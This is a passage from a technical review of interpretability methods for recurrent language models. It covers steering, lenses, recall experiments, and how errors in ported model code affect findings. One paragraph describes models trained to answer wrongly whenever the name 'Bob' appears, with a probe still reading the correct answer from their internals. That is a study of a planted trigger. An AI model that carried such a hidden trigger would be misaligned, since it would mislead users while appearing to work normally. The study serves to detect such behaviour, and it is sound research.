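To steer the models, Paulo and colleagues took the average activations for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added the difference to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same dataset. These figures don't show that Mamba is harder to steer. They are the largest effects over all layers, so a model with more layers has more chances of a high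 value. The steering vectors were also left at their natural lengths, which differ between models, so a multiplier of 3 adds a vector of a different length in each.

They could also steer Mamba and RWKV through the recurrent state. Adding vectors to both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change in the residual stream already reaches the state.

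The second method was the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step directly to the residual stream of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. In the early layers, Mamba's predictions were much worse than RWKV's because the Mamba models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits (tied embeddings), a design choice unrelated to recurrence. Near the input, the residual stream is still close to the current token's own vector, and the dot product of a vector with itself is usually larger than with other vectors, so the lens returns the token the model has just read. The tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer, gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers.

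For the third method, Paulo and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe trained only on "Alice" prompts could still recover the right answer from the models' internal values on "Bob" prompts, in both Mamba and BTLM.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for concepts that a model uses but doesn't output. For example, to complete a sentence about the northern border of the state with the Space Needle, a model might use the concept of Seattle as an intermediate step before outputting Canada. They read such concepts with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses J, the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to an internal value, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a value by J gives its approximate effect on the final residual stream, and the model's output step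 turns the result into a ranking of tokens. The same calculation works for both the residual stream and the recurrent state.

The main model was Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The table gives scores for five of the six kinds of task. A score is higher if the concept ranks near the top in at least one layer. The joint lens scales the two readings to the same length and adds them. The last column repeats this with the state's entries in scrambled order.

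| Task | Residual stream | State | Joint | Joint, state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state contains readable concepts that the residual stream shows less well. But on four of these tasks the scrambled version also scores higher than the residual stream alone, so part of the joint lens's advantage, and most of it on poetry, doesn't depend on reading the state correctly.

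Wang and Reid also tried to replace one concept with another during a run. Let a and b be the directions of the old and the new concept, each of length 1. Their new method adds |x·a|(b − a) to the internal value x, which always moves x towards b. Without the absolute value, x would move away from b whenever x·a is negative. In Mamba-2, the new concept entered the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials with this method, compared with 114 with an earlier method that exchanges the amounts of the two concepts. In Pythia, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters, it did so in 298 of 399 trials with the new method and 242 with the earlier one.

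Making a model name the new concept is easier than making it reason with that concept. When the task required a further step, such as naming the language of the new country, the model often just output the country's name. The two methods also made edits of different sizes, so the higher counts don't show that the new method works better when the edits are equally large.

### Training small recurrent layers side by side

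None of these studies isolates the effect of the architecture, because published models also differ in their training. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, avoided this by training small models from scratch, with about 29,000 parameters and 1,024 numbers of state. Each model saw a list of key-value pairs and had to fill in the values for some of the keys. These are the average scores with 32 pairs:

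| Layer | Without a short convolution | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| RWKV-7 layer | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| Mamba-2, plain PyTorch | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| Mamba-2, official kernel | | 0.867 |

The convolution adds more than 0.3 in every comparison, so earlier studies that compared Mamba with recurrent layers without a convolution may have measured the effect of the convolution rather than that of the recurrence.

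The table also shows how much a comparison can depend on the code. With a convolution, Gated DeltaNet leads the plain PyTorch version of Mamba-2 by 0.39. Its lead was 0.10 in a direct comparison with the official kernel, and 0.045 (1.000 against 0.955) after Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rate for both. They attribute the plain version's low score to poorer training and don't claim that its equations are wrong. Loading the same weights into both Mamba-2 versions and comparing the outputs would show whether they compute the same function. If they do, the gap must come from training, such as from different starting values or precision.

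The ranking also depends on which Mamba-2 version is used. The plain version scored 0.592, below the 0.653 of the RWKV-7 layer without a convolution, but the difference is within the noise. In a separate run, another Mamba-2 model with the same state size scored higher than that RWKV-7 layer (0.849 against 0.702).

The RWKV-7 layer may also differ from the published one. Boesch and Wee print its update with the removal rate a on the side that reads the state, the same swap of factors described earlier for RWKV-7 ports. Their code may be correct even if the equation is wrong. They also trained the layer from scratch, so it could have adapted to a different update rule, which published RWKV-7 weights could not do. The effect on recall is therefore hard to predict.

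### When a port error could explain a result

A port error could explain a result if it is large enough to produce the reported difference. In a hypothetical example, a researcher patches a value in a Mamba-2 port, and the gap between the logits of two names grows by 0.30. This effect depends on four logits, two from each run. If each logit is off by at most e, the effect is off by at most 4e.

- With e = 0.0002, the effect in the reference lies between 0.2992 and 0.3008. Port error can't explain it.
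- With e = 0.2, it lies between −0.5 and 1.1, so even its direction is uncertain.

The second range is a worst case. If the port shifts the gap by the same 0.15 with and without the patch, the shifts cancel and the measured effect is exactly right. If it shifts the gap by −0.15 without the patch and by +0.15 with it, the true effect is zero. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to make the same patch in both programs. Comparing ordinary outputs can't do this, because patching may bring the model into states that the comparison never covered.

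Comparing architectures requires a more accurate port than establishing a finding about one model. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the effect is 0.30 in the Mamba-2 port and 0.25 in a transformer running its original code. With e = 0.02, the Mamba-2 effect could be off by 0.08, so it would still be clearly positive but could be smaller than the transformer's. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove a fixed error.

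This is the best argument for exactness in comparisons, but the argument requires accuracy in the quantity the study measures. Token-exactness doesn't guarantee that accuracy. As an earlier section showed, a port could match 64 greedy tokens with logit errors of 0.125. Its patching effects could then be off by up to 0.5.

The same calculation works for published results. If no logit is off by more than e, each loss is off by at most 2e. The 1.70 nats in Jiang and Zhang's study is a difference between two losses, so an error could account for all of it only if e were at least 0.425, about 2,000 times the tolerance in the float32 test of the JAX port. In their retrieval test, a trial succeeded if the loss was below 3. The average loss was 0.03 for the intact model and 9.70 without the specialists, so reversing a typical trial would take a logit error of about 1.5 for the intact model and 3.4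 for the other. Rounding can't cause errors this large, but a programming mistake could.

Smaller measured effects are less reliable. Changing the step sizes in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model raised the loss on the first tokens by only 0.03 nats, which a logit error of 0.0075 could produce. Even with such an error, the effect would still be small, but its exact size would be uncertain.

The six studies report few tests of their model code:

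| Study | Code for the recurrent models | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and Garriga-Alonso | Mamba Lens | No comparison with the official code |
| Jiang and Zhang | Modified PyTorch forward pass for Mamba-2 | Reproducibility, but no comparison with the official kernel |
| Yarden and colleagues | Official library structure, with converted weights for the NVIDIA model | None for the conversion |
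| Paulo and colleagues | Published models from Hugging Face | None in the description of the methods |
| Wang and Reid | Published models with added Jacobian lenses | Numerical checks of the lens calculation |
| Boesch and Wee | Plain PyTorch, trained from scratch | Accuracy after training, against the official Mamba-2 kernel |

Wang and Reid also disclose that one trial out of 728, a Mamba-3 trial near the top-five cutoff, gave a different result when replayed. This does not affect their conclusions.

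None of the findings described here is known to result from a faulty port. This is only weak evidence that the ports are correct, because few of the studies describe a test that would have revealed a fault, and it doesn't extend to findings elsewhere in the literature. The zero convolution weight, the low score of the plain Mamba-2 version and the printed RWKV-7 update are worth checking, but none has been shown to be a port error.

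### The case against requiring exactness

Many findings don't need an exact port. Rounding errors can't explain why a model goes from 30 correct retrievals to none, so reducing the logit error from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds little support for such a result. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing two runs of the same program. Yarden and colleagues used the same converted weights with and without the marker, and Wang and Reid compared the residual stream and the state of the same model. A port error would have to affect the two sides of the comparison differently to produce the result.

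A study that uses the official code and weights doesn't need a port. As the previous section showed, such studies can include work on the residual stream and even some experiments on the recurrence, such as changing Mamba-2's step sizes. If a second model with separately written code gives the same result, that may be better evidence than a parity test on the first model, since it also shows that the result isn't peculiar to one set of weights.

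These arguments hold for rounding errors, but programming mistakes can have large effects. The fault in the Transformers library's Qwen3.5 code made recurrent layers ignore the whole prompt when several new tokens arrived together. A researcher who tested retrieval that way could have concluded that the architecture forgets almost everything, and the size of the effect would have made the conclusion look safer. Such faults probably make recurrent models look worse than they are, because a random mistake is more likely to damage a trained model than to improve it. This would bias a comparison in favour of a transformer whose code many more people have tested.

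How much checking is reasonable therefore depends on the claim. A claim of a large effect inside one model needs a check that rules out gross mistakes, such as comparing logits on a few long prompts. For a claim of a small difference between architectures, the error should be measured, preferably for the intervention itself, and be well below that difference.

### Differences that an exact port leaves in place

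Even if every program matched its reference bit for bit, a difference between two models could have other causes than their architecture.

Training is the most important factor in these comparisons. Boesch and Wee gave their models only four key-value pairs, followed by distracting tokens and then a question. All the recurrent layers scored at chance, while attention answered perfectly. They then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, and the score of a bidirectional Gated DeltaNet model rose from 0.021 to 1.000 with the same architecture. With varied distances, seven of ten training runs succeeded, compared with one in a control that instead asked more questions per text. A forward-only version succeeded in five of ten. Under varied distances, attention with learned position embeddings failed in all five runs, while attention with rotary positions succeeded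 in six of ten. Either architecture could appear better, depending on the training schedule and the type of attention.

Tokenizers also affect which test cases count, because Wang and Reid score only single-token concepts. The number of usable steering trials ranged from 335 for Mamba-2 to 728 for Mamba-3. Model size also matters, because an intervention can hardly redirect reasoning that a model can't do. Before any intervention, Pythia answered 19 of 90 two-step questions correctly, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model answered 25. Nemotron-3.5, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid with attention layers, answered 49.

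If circuits aren't unique, two researchers with identical programs can identify different ones. Jiang and Zhang predicted an overlap of 0.4 between their own measure of the state sink and at least three of four others, where overlap is the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. The actual overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, compared with about 0.05 by chance. If a study of a port finds different heads from a study of the reference, that is therefore evidence of a port error only if both studies selected heads by the same method.

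States also have no common meaning across architectures, or even across correct programs for one architecture. The Jacobian lens partly solves this problem. If a port's state is twice the reference's, the derivative with respect to that state is half as large, so their product, which is the lens's reading, is the same. This holds for any fixed, invertible linear change of the state, provided that the researcher fits the lens in the same program that produces the state. Wang and Reid's steering edits, with directions of length 1, have the same effect if the whole state is scaled by one factor or rotated, but generally not if each channel is scaled differently.

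If the change varies from token to token, averaging the derivatives causes an error even in the reading. Wang and Reid handle this for Mamba-3, whose recurrence involves rotations, by expressing the state and the derivative in the current token's frame before averaging. An mLSTM state would need similar treatment, because its stored scale changes with a running maximum that is separate for each head.

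Even correct lens readings can measure different things in different architectures. Wang and Reid showed each model a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens could still find. They found 6.7 in Mamba-2's state and 2.1 in Pythia's residual stream. But Pythia stores information about earlier words in the key-value cache, which this lens doesn't read. The upper limit of 7.2 words for Mamba-2's state and residual stream together is the sum of the two counts, so its residual stream holds about 0.5 words, fewer than the 2.1 in Pythia's.
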